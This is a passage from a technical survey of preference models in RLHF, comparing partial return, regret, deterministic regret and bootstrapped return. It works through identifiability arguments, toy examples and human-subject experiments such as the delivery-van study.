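Regret therefore depends on where a segment starts and ends. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* points out that V\*(s₀) cancels when two segments start in the same state. If both also end in terminal states, the end values are zero, and the regret model predicts the same answers as the partial return model. The two whole runs of the fork meet these conditions, so both models predict that people choose left 73 percent of the time.

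When outcomes are random, the second formula would reward luck. An optimal action can turn out badly, and a foolish one can turn out well. Knox and colleagues therefore subtract the effect of luck on each step, which is the difference between R(s,a,s′) + γV\*(s′) and Q\*(s,a). This leads back to the first formula. In the gamble with 11 for a win, −10 for a loss and even odds, taking the risk has a regret of 0 whether the agent wins or loses, and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. People should then be indifferent between a win and a loss, and at β = 1 they should prefer either one to playing safe 62 percent of the time. (If they computed regret from the outcome they saw, they would prefer the win to the loss.)

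### Why the optimal policies are identifiable

Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model identifies the optimal policies in every task and for every fixed segment length, even if the learner doesn't know the discount. About people's errors, the theorem assumes only that the segment with less regret wins more than half the time and that segments with equal regret tie. Boltzmann comparisons and the answers of people who never err both meet this condition.

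The proof, slightly rearranged, has five steps.

1. The true reward function and discount predict the observed choice rates exactly. With unlimited data, any other pair that fits equally well must predict the same rates.
2. The rates determine the order of all n-step segments by regret, since the segment that wins more than half the time has less regret.
3. The segments at the top of this order have zero regret. Such segments always exist, because the agent can start in any state and act optimally for n steps.
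4. An action is optimal in a state exactly when some top segment begins with it. If the action is optimal, following it with more optimal actions gives a segment with zero regret. If it isn't, the first step already has positive regret, and no later step can make up for that.
5. Two reward functions that fit the data equally well therefore have the same top segments, the same optimal actions in every state and the same optimal policies.

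Segments may run past the end of a task here, since no action in a terminal state is a mistake.

The proof uses only the order of the segments, so ordinal information is enough for regret, even if the error rate varies from pair to pair. For partial return, such variation left the learner with only ordinal information, which was too little to solve the gamble.

The three situations in which partial return failed show why. In the gamble at even odds, lowering the win from 11 to 9 makes the safe action better than the risky one. If people judge by regret, the rate at which they choose the risky action then falls from 62 to 38 percent, and people who make no errors switch to the safe action. About 16 Boltzmann answers put the two rates two standard errors apart. When people judged by partial return, it took tens of thousands of answers to tell the two rewards apart at β = 1.

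Adding a constant to every reward also changes people's answers whenever it changes the best action. Suppose an agent stands next to the goal in the grid world, with a discount of 0.9. If each step gives −1, entering the goal has no regret and stepping away has a regret of 1.71, so people prefer entering 85 percent of the time. If each step gives +1, the agent does best by wandering forever, which gives a return of 10. Entering the goal gives a return of 1, so its regret is 9, and people prefer it about once in 8,100 answers. If people judged by partial return, they would split evenly in both cases, because the two steps earn the same reward.

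The learner doesn't need to know the discount either, even with one-step segments, because people already take it into account when they judge by regret. In the version of the fork where turning right gives 1 and leaving u gives 2, the agent should go left if γ is above 0.5. With γ = 0.6, turning right has a regret of 0.2, and people prefer the step to the left 55 percent of the time. With γ = 0.4, turning left has a regret of 0.2, and the rate falls to 45 percent.

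### The size of each mistake

If people make Boltzmann errors with a known β, comparisons of segments of any one length determine the optimal advantage exactly, so the learner can also find out how much worse each action is than the best one. No published theorem seems to state this, but the argument is short.

Choose any state s and action a. Among the n-step segments that begin with a in s, the ones with the least regret continue with optimal actions, so their regret is −A\*(s,a) and comes from the first step alone. The learner can recognise such a segment because no other segment with the same beginning beats it more than half the time. It then looks at how often people prefer this segment to one of the best segments overall, which have zero regret. If the rate is P,

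A\*(s,a) = (1/β) · log[P / (1 − P)].

In the fork with β = 1, people prefer the right-hand run to the left-hand run 26.9 percent of the time. The log-odds of that preference are log(0.269/0.731) = −1, which is the advantage of turning right.

Skalse and colleagues used the same formula to recover rewards from partial return, but they needed the empty segment to fix the zero point. With regret, the best segments fix it. Because these have the same length as the others, the constant shift is determined even when all segments have equal length.

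The derivation doesn't use the discount factor γ. Comparisons of segments with two or more steps usually reveal γ too, because a mistake on the second step counts only γ times as much as the same mistake on the first. One-step segments don't reveal γ, but the theorem shows that the learner can find the optimal policies without it.

The learner has to require that the best action in every state has an advantage of zero. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues consider a learner that fits a number to every state-action pair without this condition. Comparing segments of equal length then once again can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every number. The constant doesn't matter if the agent takes the action with the highest number in each state, but it can do harm if someone uses the numbers as rewards.

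*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) describes another way to avoid the constant. The method assumes an agent that values variety in its actions as well as reward. For such an agent, the advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy takes it. The method can therefore fit a policy directly to the comparisons, without learning a reward function or running reinforcement learning. The policy's probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which rules out a constant shift. With unlimited data, the method converges to the optimal policy.

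Demonstrations can reveal the same advantages as regret comparisons. Skalse and colleagues study a "Boltzmann-rational" agent, which takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA\*(s,a)). In any state, the probability of an action divided by that of the best action is exp(βA\*(s,a)), so anyone who watches the agent long enough in every state can work out the advantages. In the fork at β = 1, this agent goes left 73 percent of the time, as often as people prefer going left.

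If people make no errors, their comparisons reveal more than demonstrations do. Knox and colleagues point out that an optimal demonstration shows that no other behaviour is better, but not whether another is just as good. Regret comparisons reveal these ties, because people choose each of two segments with equal regret half the time.

### What the advantage leaves open

Skalse and colleagues proved that the optimal advantage, even when known for every state and action, determines a transition reward only up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution.

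Neither change affects the advantage, since shaping lowers V\*(s) and Q\*(s,a) by the same Φ(s) and redistribution changes neither. For the converse, suppose R and R′ have the same optimal advantage, and let Φ(s) be the difference between their optimal values, V\*(s) − V′\*(s). Shaping R with this Φ changes its optimal Q-function from

A\*(s,a) + V\*(s) to A\*(s,a) + V′\*(s),

which is the optimal Q-function of R′. Two reward functions with the same optimal Q-function give each action the same expected reward, because this is Q\*(s,a) minus the discounted expected value of the next state. They can differ only in how they spread that reward over the possible next states, and such a difference is a next-state redistribution.

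In the fork, r and r′ both give turning right an advantage of −1 and every other step an advantage of 0. People who judge by regret are therefore evenly split between the step out of u and the step from s to u under both reward functions, so this comparison no longer distinguishes r from r′, as it did when people judged by partial return.

Longer segments or more start states don't help regret comparisons narrow down the reward function. If some runs begin in u, comparisons by return can distinguish r from r′, but people who judge by regret prefer the run from u to the right-hand run from s 73 percent of the time under either reward function. Shaping the reward with any potential that is zero at terminal states leaves regret comparisons unchanged, whatever the potential's values at the start states.

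On the endless grid of 100 squares with four deterministic moves each, regret comparisons determine 300 of the rewards' 400 degrees of freedom, because the best move in each square has an advantage of zero and the other three moves contribute one number each. Comparisons of discounted partial returns for equal-length segments determined 399. Comparisons of whole runs from a single corner also determined 300. In a deterministic task, a run's return equals the value of its starting state minus the run's regret, so comparing whole runs from one state gives the same information as comparing their regret.

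Redistributing reward between the gamble's two outcomes can leave regret unchanged. If the odds are even, playing safe has a regret of 0.5 and taking the risk has a regret of 0, whether winning and losing give rewards of 11 and −10 or 1 and 0. Comparisons by regret therefore cannot distinguish these two reward functions, although comparisons by partial return can.

Knox and colleagues say that people who judge by regret compare lotteries, so their comparisons can reveal whether a gamble is worth taking. But they compare only the lotteries that the environment offers. If an experimenter could lower the chance of winning to 40 percent, people would refuse the gamble with payoffs of 11 and −10 but accept the one with payoffs of 1 and 0, which would still be worth 0.4. Regret comparisons in the original task don't include a gamble at those odds. The two reward functions therefore lead to the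 same action at even odds but can lead to different actions if the environment changes.

One member of the family is the advantage function. In the fork, it gives −1 for turning right and 0 for everything else. Knox and colleagues (2023) show that shaping the true reward with Φ = V\* and then averaging over next states produces this function. It has the same optimal policies as the true reward whatever discount the agent uses, because the best reward in every state is 0. The best possible return is therefore also 0, and an action's Q-value is its immediate reward. By contrast, r″, another member of the family, makes the agent turn the wrong way if the discount rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

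### Rewards over states and actions

Even when a reward can't vary with the next state, it matters whether people judge whole runs by regret or by return, as a delayed version of the gamble shows. Skalse and colleagues remark that demonstrations and trajectory comparisons leave the same ambiguity in these narrower domains, which the slippery fork contradicted. Their reasoning is that next-state redistribution alone can't change a state-action reward. Since the Boltzmann-rational policy contains the same information as regret comparisons, the remark would also imply that the choice between regret and return makes no difference for whole runs.

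An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can play safe or take a risk. Playing safe gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the task. Taking the risk gives no immediate reward and leads to state u or v with equal probability. Leaving u gives 2, leaving v gives 0, and either ends the task. The risk is therefore worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.5, and playing safe has an advantage of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. A second reward function gives 0.5 for taking the risk and nothing for leaving u or v, with the reward for playing safe unchanged. The risk is still worth 0.5, so all advantages stay the same. But the discounted return from taking the risk is now 0.5 whether the agent reaches u or v, whereas under the first reward function it was 1 through u and 0 through v.

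The table shows how often people prefer the first run to the second at β = 1.

| Runs that people compare | By return, first reward | By return, second reward | By regret, either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk leading to u, or safe | 67% | 55% | 55% |
| Risk leading to v, or safe | 43% | 55% | 55% |
| Risk leading to u, or risk leading to v | 73% | 50% | 50% |

Both reward functions depend only on the state and action. An observer can distinguish them using comparisons by return, but not using regret comparisons or by watching a Boltzmann-rational agent, which takes the risk 55 percent of the time under both.

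The remark fails because two changes that would each take a reward function out of the domain can keep it inside when combined. Shaping the first reward with a potential of 2 at u and 0 elsewhere removes the reward for leaving u. It also gives the risk a reward of 1 if it leads to u and 0 if it leads to v, so the reward no longer depends only on the state and action. Redistribution can then replace both numbers with their average, 0.5, which gives the second reward function.

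In general, a state-action reward R has the same optimal advantage as

R(s,a) + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s),

where E[Φ(S′)] is the expected potential of the next state, and Φ can be any potential that is zero at terminal states. One number per non-terminal state always stays free. On the 100-square grid that wraps around at the edges, this means 100 free numbers whether moves are deterministic or random. Random moves made comparisons of whole runs by return far more informative, but they don't help here, because people who judge by regret treat all outcomes of an action alike.

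### Rewards over states

For a state reward, the added term must not depend on the action either, so the expected potential of the next state must be the same for every action available in a state. Comparisons of whole runs by return are stricter and require the potential itself to be the same at all states that can come next.

In deterministic tasks the two conditions are the same, so regret comparisons in the fork and grid tasks leave the same ambiguity as comparing whole runs from one start state by their return.

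When outcomes are random, judging by regret can hide a preference completely. Suppose an agent in s chooses between "middle", which always leads to m, and "spread", which leads to u or v with equal probability. Leaving s gives no reward. Leaving u, m or v gives 2, 1 or 0 respectively and ends the task. Both actions have the same expected return, so neither has any regret, and every comparison is a tie, just as it would be if the person didn't care about the outcomes. If people judged by return instead, at β = 1 they would prefer a run through u to a run through v 88 percent of the time.

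Regret comparisons determine only one combination of the four rewards here (R(s), R(u), R(m) and R(v)). That combination is R(m) − [R(u) + R(v)]/2, which is zero. Comparisons of whole runs by return determine two combinations, the differences between the rewards at u, m and v.

### Where the planning happens

Regret comparisons can identify the optimal policies because people have already worked out which actions are best. When people judge by return, they only have to recognise what they like, and the learner can do the planning. *SP3O* objects that the regret model expects too much of people, since estimating the advantage requires understanding how the whole environment responds to actions. Knox and colleagues concede that the regret model's assumption is less plausible when people lack expertise, and compare it with imitation learning's assumption that people can demonstrate good behaviour.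 If people are mistaken about which actions are best, unlimited regret comparisons will identify the policy they believe to be optimal.

Knox and colleagues' simulations show how much the planning can help when it is correct. They randomly generated 100 deterministic grid tasks and had a program compare pairs of three-step segments, either by regret or by partial return. The learner always assumed the model that the program used. Learning from regret produced near-optimal behaviour (above 0.9 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 1) in more tasks at every data set size, with and without errors. The difference in return was statistically significant in 86 percent of the comparisons between the two methods. However, the program that answered by regret knew the optimal value of every state, so each answer contained information that the other learner had to work out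 for itself.

Learning a reward function from regret also takes more computation. To predict choices under a candidate reward, the learner needs that candidate's optimal values, which change whenever it adjusts the candidate. Knox and colleagues avoid solving the task again each time by preparing a collection of policies in advance. For each policy, they compute how much of each feature, such as steps on a brick road, it is expected to accumulate. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, the learner can quickly estimate every policy's return under the current weights and use a smoothed maximum of these estimates as the optimal value. This works only as well as the collection covers good behaviour, and it was still slower than learning from partial return.

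*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) questions whether people should assume optimal behaviour. A car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or by a long detour. A perfect driver should take the short road, but a trained agent that makes occasional mistakes may drive off the cliff. The paper's model therefore replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy that people expect the agent to follow.

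Their simplest example puts a second decision after the gamble. Taking the risk leads to a state where one action wins and the other loses, and playing safe gives 0. Suppose winning gives 1, losing gives −1, and there is no discounting. An optimal agent would take the risk and then win. But if people expect the agent to choose the losing action three times out of four, they value the risk at −0.5 and prefer playing safe. A learner that assumed the regret model would conclude from this preference that playing safe is optimal.

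People's answers to other comparisons could reveal the error. In the regret model, the best actions of any two states tie, so people would prefer each one half the time. In the example, if people expect the agent to play safe at the start, playing safe is no better than they expect, while the winning action in the second state is 1.5 better than they expect. At β = 1, they would therefore prefer the winning action to playing safe 82 percent of the time.

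If the learner knew which policy people had in mind, it could recover the reward up to shaping and redistribution and plan with it. Skalse and colleagues proved their result for the advantage of any known policy as well as for the optimal advantage, and the ambiguity is the same. The advantages average zero under the known policy, which again fixes the zero point. Dandekar and colleagues note that people should assume optimal behaviour if they give unlimited error-free answers and the agent can learn any policy. Their objection therefore matters most when data are limited or noisy, or when the agent can't represent an optimal policy.

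### Two definitions of success

Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons by partial return can determine the reward exactly, while Knox and colleagues prove that such comparisons may not even determine the optimal policies. For regret, it is Knox and colleagues who call the model identifiable, while the lemma by Skalse and colleagues implies that comparisons leave much of the reward undetermined.

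When people judge by regret, a difference between two reward functions matters only if it changes the goal. Shaping and redistribution change the reward but not the goal, because they leave the optimal policies the same.

What partial return identifies depends on the data. Skalse and colleagues rely on segments of every length and on Boltzmann errors, while Knox and colleagues fix the length, leave the discount unknown and also consider people who never err. Under the assumptions of Skalse and colleagues, partial return would pass the test that Knox and colleagues set, since a learner that knows the reward and the discount can compute the optimal policies. The learner wouldn't have to know the discount in advance, because comparing one-step segments with the empty segment reveals the rewards, and two-step segments then show how much the second reward is discounted.

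Knox and colleagues give a different explanation, that Skalse and colleagues changed the problem by having people compare distributions over trajectories. This is true of the theorem on lotteries but not of the theorem on segments, which depends on varied segment lengths and Boltzmann errors.

The two ways of judging can also complement each other. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out something the other leaves open. In a discounted task that never ends, or one where the agent can avoid the end, equal-length comparisons by partial return leave only a constant shift in the reward undetermined. Regret comparisons would reveal this shift unless every policy has the same expected discounted number of steps before the end, in which case the shift is harmless. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions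 or outcomes, depending on their training and how an experimenter asks, so an experimenter could try to collect both kinds of answer.

The table leaves aside impossible transitions. The last two rows hold for any single segment length. The learner is given β wherever people make Boltzmann errors, and it is given the discount in every row except the third. Regret comparisons would identify the optimal policies even if the discount were unknown.

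| People judge by | Segments | Errors | What stays open about a transition reward | Does the data always identify the optimal policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Every length | Boltzmann | Nothing | Yes |
| Partial return | One length | Boltzmann | At least a constant shift, unless segments run past the end | No, if the agent can affect how long a run lasts |
| Partial return | One step, discount unknown | Boltzmann | A constant shift, and the discount | No |
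| Partial return | One length | None | At least the scale | No |
| Regret | One length | Boltzmann | Potential shaping and next-state redistribution | Yes |
| Regret | One length | None | Shaping, redistribution and at least the scale | Yes |

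## What if people also weigh where a segment ends?

Partial return leaves out everything that happens after a segment. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the second contains a penalty. Regret correctly favors the escape, but it also removes luck from the score, so people who judge by regret don't care whether a gamble won or lost.

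Several models lie between these two. They sum the rewards inside a segment and add a value for its final state. They differ in whose estimate of that value they use, which greatly affects what comparisons can determine.

### Regret with the luck left in

In deterministic tasks, a segment's regret is the value of its start state minus the sum of its partial return and the discounted value of its end state. Knox and colleagues call this deterministic regret and suggest that it may also suit stochastic tasks in which people judge the outcomes they saw.

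*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* uses the same formula with the opposite sign and no discount. If G(σ) is the partial return of an n-step segment, its change in expected return is

[G(σ) + V\*(sₙ)] − V\*(s₀).

The larger the change in expected return, the smaller the deterministic regret, so the two models predict the same choices. To show how they differ from standard regret, the paper uses a vehicle that can enter a tunnel and come out at a random other tunnel. One of these has a sheep on top, and coming out there loses 50 points. Change in expected return ranks the run with the best outcome highest, while standard regret ranks the run with the best decisions highest.

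The gamble is a numerical example of the same difference. With even odds and rewards of 11 for a win and −10 for a loss, V\* is 0.5 at the start, and the scores are as follows:

| What people see | Partial return | Negated regret | Negated deterministic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A win | 11 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Playing safe | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A loss | −10 | 0 | −10.5 |

No published theorem seems to say what comparisons by deterministic regret determine, but the answer follows from earlier results. The negated deterministic regret of a single step is

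D(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s),

which is the reward after potential shaping with Φ = V\*. The score of a longer segment is the discounted sum of these numbers. People who judge by deterministic regret therefore answer exactly like people who judge by partial return and have the reward function D.

With Boltzmann errors, comparisons of one-step segments determine D up to a constant. Together with the transition probabilities, they also determine the constant, because averaging D over the possible next states gives the optimal advantage of an action, which must be zero for the best action in every state.

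Shaping the reward leaves D unchanged, because the changes in V\* cancel the change in reward. Two reward functions with the same D differ only by shaping, and the potential is the difference between their optimal values. Comparisons by deterministic regret therefore determine a transition reward up to potential shaping. Next-state redistribution doesn't affect comparisons by standard regret, but it would change people's answers here. For example, people would be evenly split between a loss and playing safe if a win gave 1 and a loss gave 0, but would almost always prefer playing safe if a win gave 11 and a loss gave −10.

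The difference is large for state-action rewards. On the endless grid of 100 squares where a move may also take the agent in either perpendicular direction, standard regret leaves 100 numbers free, while deterministic regret leaves two. Comparing whole runs that start from one square by their return also leaves two.

If people take luck into account when they compare segments and never err, their answers don't show whether to take the gamble, as Knox and colleagues point out. Partial return has the same problem.

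### Dropping the value of the start

In an appendix, Knox and colleagues also consider people who ignore the value of the starting state. The score is then G(σ) + γⁿV\*(sₙ), which they call expected return. If both segments start in the same state, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* assumes for its data, this score leads to the same choice as deterministic regret.

If the segments start in different states, leaving out V\*(s₀) removes nearly all the ambiguity. In the fork under r, the step out of u scores 2 and the step from s to u scores 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. At β = 1, people therefore prefer the step out of u 73 percent of the time. Under r′ the scores are 0 and 1, so they prefer it 27 percent of the time. Regret, deterministic or not, gives a tie under both r and r′.

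In general, one-step comparisons determine R(s,a,s′) + γV\*(s′) up to a constant. Averaging over next states gives Q\*(s,a), maximizing over actions gives V\*(s), and subtracting γV\*(s′) leaves the reward. The constant doesn't affect which policies are optimal. This relies on people knowing the true optimal values, since the learner computes those values and assumes that people use the same ones.

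### Separating goals from beliefs

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* drops that assumption. Its bootstrapped return is

r(s₀,a₀) + … + r(sₙ₋₁,aₙ₋₁) + V(sₙ),

where V can be any function of states. It stands for what the person expects to follow, which may be wrong. The learner estimates both r and V from the comparisons and then gives only r to the agent.

The paper justifies this score with two axioms about a person's preferences. Under the first, there is a reward function such that, between two lotteries over endless runs, the person prefers the one with the higher expected return as the discount approaches 1. The person therefore always prefers a lottery with a higher average reward per step.

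The second axiom connects segments to lotteries. The person has in mind a policy and transition probabilities, which may be wrong, and imagines every segment continuing according to them. They prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the lottery over imagined continuations of the first to the lottery over imagined continuations of the second. The long-run share of time that the imagined process spends in each state must also not depend on where it started.

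The alignment theorem shows that if both axioms hold, some pair of functions r and V explains all the person's preferences between segments. It also shows that in any such pair, r ranks lotteries over endless runs as the person does.

The first part holds because beliefs can affect the score through only two terms. Let m be the average reward per step in the imagined future. A segment's score relative to this average is the sum of its rewards minus m for each step, plus V(sₙ), the total by which the imagined rewards after it exceed m. A false belief can change V or m, but m is the same for every state and action, so subtracting it from all rewards doesn't affect the ranking of endless runs.

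For the second part, the proof compares segments that end in the same state, so V cancels. One segment repeats a single state-action pair many times, and the other mixes the best and worst pairs. If the repeated pair's reward lies 70 percent of the way from the worst to the best, people will switch from preferring the repeated pair to preferring the mixture when the best pair makes up about 70 percent of the mixture. Proportions of time in a long segment play the same role as probabilities in a lottery, so people's choices can reveal how large the rewards are even if they make no errors.

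This proof uses segments that repeat any state-action pair and then move to a chosen end state, whether or not the environment allows those transitions. Many of these segments can't occur in a real task, so the theorem doesn't show which data are enough in practice.

Regret offers no such protection against false beliefs. In the paper's example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, so they prefer to see it go left. A learner that assumes regret and uses the real grid's transitions can fit this preference only with a large reward at the left edge, whereas one that assumes bootstrapped return can instead give the left edge a high value without changing its reward.

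### Two people with one goal

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* tests the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people. Both want the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. Each step there gives a reward of 1, and steps anywhere else give 0. Both believe that each step brings the robot closer to the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in place. The second person also believes that the robot can go through a wall and come out on the opposite side.

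These beliefs lead to different answers. The bottom left corner is eight moves from the goal for the first person and two for the second. Measured against the long-run average reward of 1 per step, its value is −8/0.9 = −8.9 for the first and −2.2 for the second. Both give the centre square a value of −4.4. Suppose both people compare a segment ending in that corner with one ending in the centre, and neither segment passes through the goal. With β = 1, the first person chooses the corner about 1 percent of the time and the second about 90 percent.

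Each segment had a length of 3 and moved at random from a random starting square. To make the problem harder, the experimenters left out pairs of segments with the same end state. The learner recovered the common reward function from either person's answers, and needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the root mean squared error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This accuracy is modest, since a reward of 0 on all 25 squares would have an error of 0.2. Learning slowed considerably when the experimenters multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8. It sped up when they fixed the end state, especially with the larger values.

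### When value can pass for reward

The experiment used a state reward, which makes reward and value easier to separate. Separating them is impossible with a transition reward and one-step segments. With a discount γ, a step's score is R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′). For any function v of states, subtracting γv(s′) from the reward and adding v(s′) to the value leaves the score, and therefore every choice, unchanged. The same change is possible with a state-action reward when transitions are deterministic, because the state and action then determine s′.

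Unlike potential shaping, this exchange can change the optimal policy. Suppose that in the fork, people have the reward r and value each state correctly, so V(u) = 2 and V(v) = 0. A learner could instead assign a reward of 3 to the step from s to v and a value of −6 to v. The step's score is still 3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0, so the learner fits all one-step comparisons. But an agent that maximises the learned reward gets 3 for going right and 1 for going left, so it goes right.

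Random outcomes and narrower domains limit this exchange as they limit potential shaping. With a state reward on the five-by-five grid, where a robot at a wall sometimes stays in place, the only remaining ambiguity is a constant shift. One-step segments would in principle have been enough there, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with rewards that depend on actions.

Even a state reward cancels out if both steps start in the same state, because both earn the same reward. People then choose by V(s′) alone. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a learner that assumes people choose by partial return can then mistake the value function for the reward.

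Longer segments help because only the last state contributes its value to the score. In the fork, the exchange relied on a low value for v to cancel the reward for going there. The whole run through v finishes at the end state, so the value of v no longer counts. The learner's wrong reward gives this run a score of 3, against 1 for the run through u, and predicts that people choose left 12 percent of the time, when they do so 73 percent of the time.

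A short calculation gives the general result for two-step segments. Suppose two explanations fit the same data, and let d be the difference between their rewards and w the difference between their values. Then for some constant c, every two-step segment satisfies

d(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γd(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²w(s₂) = c.

If the second step stays the same, the first term can't change either, however the agent got to s₁. So d depends only on the state that a step enters, and we can write it as g(s₁) for the first step and g(s₂) for the second. The equation becomes

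g(s₁) + γg(s₂) + γ²w(s₂) = c,

so g must have the same value at all states that lead directly to s₂. On the endless grid with four deterministic moves per square, the four neighbours of any square must share one value. This leaves one free number for the black squares and one for the white. If the agent can also stay where it is, only a constant shift remains.

The argument assumes that people compare segments with different start states. If both segments in a pair start in the same state, comparing them cannot reveal potential shaping, however long the segments are. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and subtracting Φ from the value changes a segment's score by −Φ(s₀), which is the same for both segments. The table shows how many degrees of freedom in the grid's 400 transition rewards the comparisons leave undetermined.

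| Length of both segments | Different start states allowed | Same start state in every pair |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 100 | 198 |
| Two steps | 2 | 100 |

When all segments have the same length, comparisons between segments with the same end state reveal everything the data can about the reward. A comparison between different end states adds information only about V, since some choice of V can account for any difference. Requiring a shared end state doesn't reduce any of the numbers above, because it only rules out some of the possible comparisons.

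Different end states also make the answers less informative when values vary a lot. The first simulated person, for example, chooses the corner over the centre about 1 percent of the time. If the segment ending in the corner contained an extra reward of 1, the rate would rise only to 3 percent. Even a learner that already knew the person's values would need about 220 answers to put these rates two standard errors apart. If both segments ended in the same square, the extra reward would raise the rate from 50 to 73 percent, and the learner would need only about 17 answers.

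### Valuing the end by the policy on show

*SP3O* (the name stands for Segment Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization) takes a more restrictive view of the end value. It assumes that people estimate how well the policy they are watching would go on from the end of the segment. For a segment of L state-action pairs, the score is the discounted sum of the first L − 1 rewards plus

γᴸ⁻¹ × [Q(s_L,a_L) + error],

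where Q belongs to the reference policy that produced the segments. People therefore only need to understand the part of the environment that this policy visits, and watching it may teach them that.

If people's estimates were exact and the learner knew the policy and the transition probabilities, even segments with a single state-action pair would determine a state-action reward up to a constant shift. Each segment's score would be Q(s,a), and subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state would leave the reward.

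SP3O converts choice rates into differences in score and uses them to adjust the policy directly, without computing a reward. The paper proves that the gradients from segments and whole runs differ only by a factor of 1/(1 − γᴸ), so both give the same direction of improvement. This holds when the reference policy is the current one, the end values are exact, and the segments' start states follow the distribution that the policy produces, with later starts discounted.

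False beliefs cause more trouble here than with bootstrapped return, because the method has no separate V to account for them. If the error in people's estimates is at most ν, the paper's bound on the error in a policy's estimated value includes a term γᴸ⁻¹ν for segments of L steps. With γ = 0.99, this term is still 0.96ν for segments of 5 steps, 0.83ν for 20 and 0.61ν for 50.

The experiments compared SP3O with three methods that use whole runs, on the simulated robots Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. Each method made 100 policy updates, with 100 repetitions per setting. At the longest time horizon, SP3O did best on all three robots for at least one of the segment lengths 5, 20 and 50. In another test on HalfCheetah, the best segment length grew with the number of steps the judge could view, as the bound suggests.

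A program supplied all the preferences, and for the end value it used the rewards that the agent collected in the rest of the run. The comparison gave every method except ZPG the same number of viewed steps, but the program also counted later rewards when it judged segments for SP3O. With γ = 0.99 and steady rewards in a long run, about 95 percent of a five-step segment's score would come from later steps, and a person who saw only the clip would have to guess that part.

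## Which model do people follow, and what does assuming the wrong one cost?

What comparisons reveal about a reward depends on how people make them, which only experiments can show. The main evidence comes from two studies by overlapping teams, mostly using the same small driving game. In both, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, though neither model predicted them very well.

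### The delivery van

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and showed them a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50 and ends the run. Hitting a sheep gives −50 and also ends the run. Each move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick, a coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. Every move has a fixed outcome. The researchers designed the game so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route from most squares is not, because they wanted the regret model's assumption that people recognise optimal behaviour to sometimes fail.

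The participants first learned the rules, with rewards expressed in dollars, and drove the van themselves. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers discarded "can't tell" answers and excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

To test the two models, the researchers gave each of them the true reward function and fitted only its scale. They measured the average cross-entropy loss on answers that they had not used for fitting. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the recorded answer, so lower is better. Tossing a coin would score 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, which corresponds to giving the recorded answer a typical probability of 54 and 57 percent. (No model could beat a coin toss on pairs that people called equal,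 so these figures understate both models somewhat.)

Another test, which didn't rely on the Boltzmann formula, compared pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the segment that gained more value between its start and its end, with a rank correlation of about 0.3 in the two groups of pairs that were large and varied enough to test. People therefore care about where a segment starts, where it ends, or both, but the test can't distinguish these because it combines the two values. The distinction matters because the preferences of people who ignored the start but knew the true value of the end would reveal nearly everything about the reward.

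The researchers also learned reward functions from the answers and computed the best policy for each. When they split the data into batches of about 181 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though regret did slightly better in nearly every batch. With batches of 18 to 90 answers, regret led to near-optimal driving more often. The difference in return was statistically significant except in the smallest batches. So in this game, assuming partial return mainly meant needing more data, but it also meant needing the extra pairs in which one segment ends early. Without those pairs, the learned policies did worse than choosing moves at random.

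These results come from a single game whose rules and rewards people had just learned. Someone judging an unfamiliar robot may have a much poorer idea of which actions are best. The van's moves also had fixed outcomes, so regret and deterministic regret made the same predictions, and the study can't show whether people give credit for luck.

### Changing how people judge

If people don't follow the model that a learner assumes, an experimenter can change the model or try to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports experiments designed to change how people turn their reward function into a choice, without changing the reward function itself. Each experiment had a control group, a group steered towards partial return and a group steered towards regret.

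One experiment displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. This isn't practical for real data collection, because computing the number requires the reward function that the data is meant to help learn. Another experiment taught people to work out one of the two quantities, gave them feedback on practice pairs, and then asked them to judge segments by that quantity. A follow-up taught people with the delivery game and then had them judge a spaceship game with different rewards. The simplest experiment changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

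The table shows how often an error-free version of each model predicted people's answers, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training on another game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
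| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

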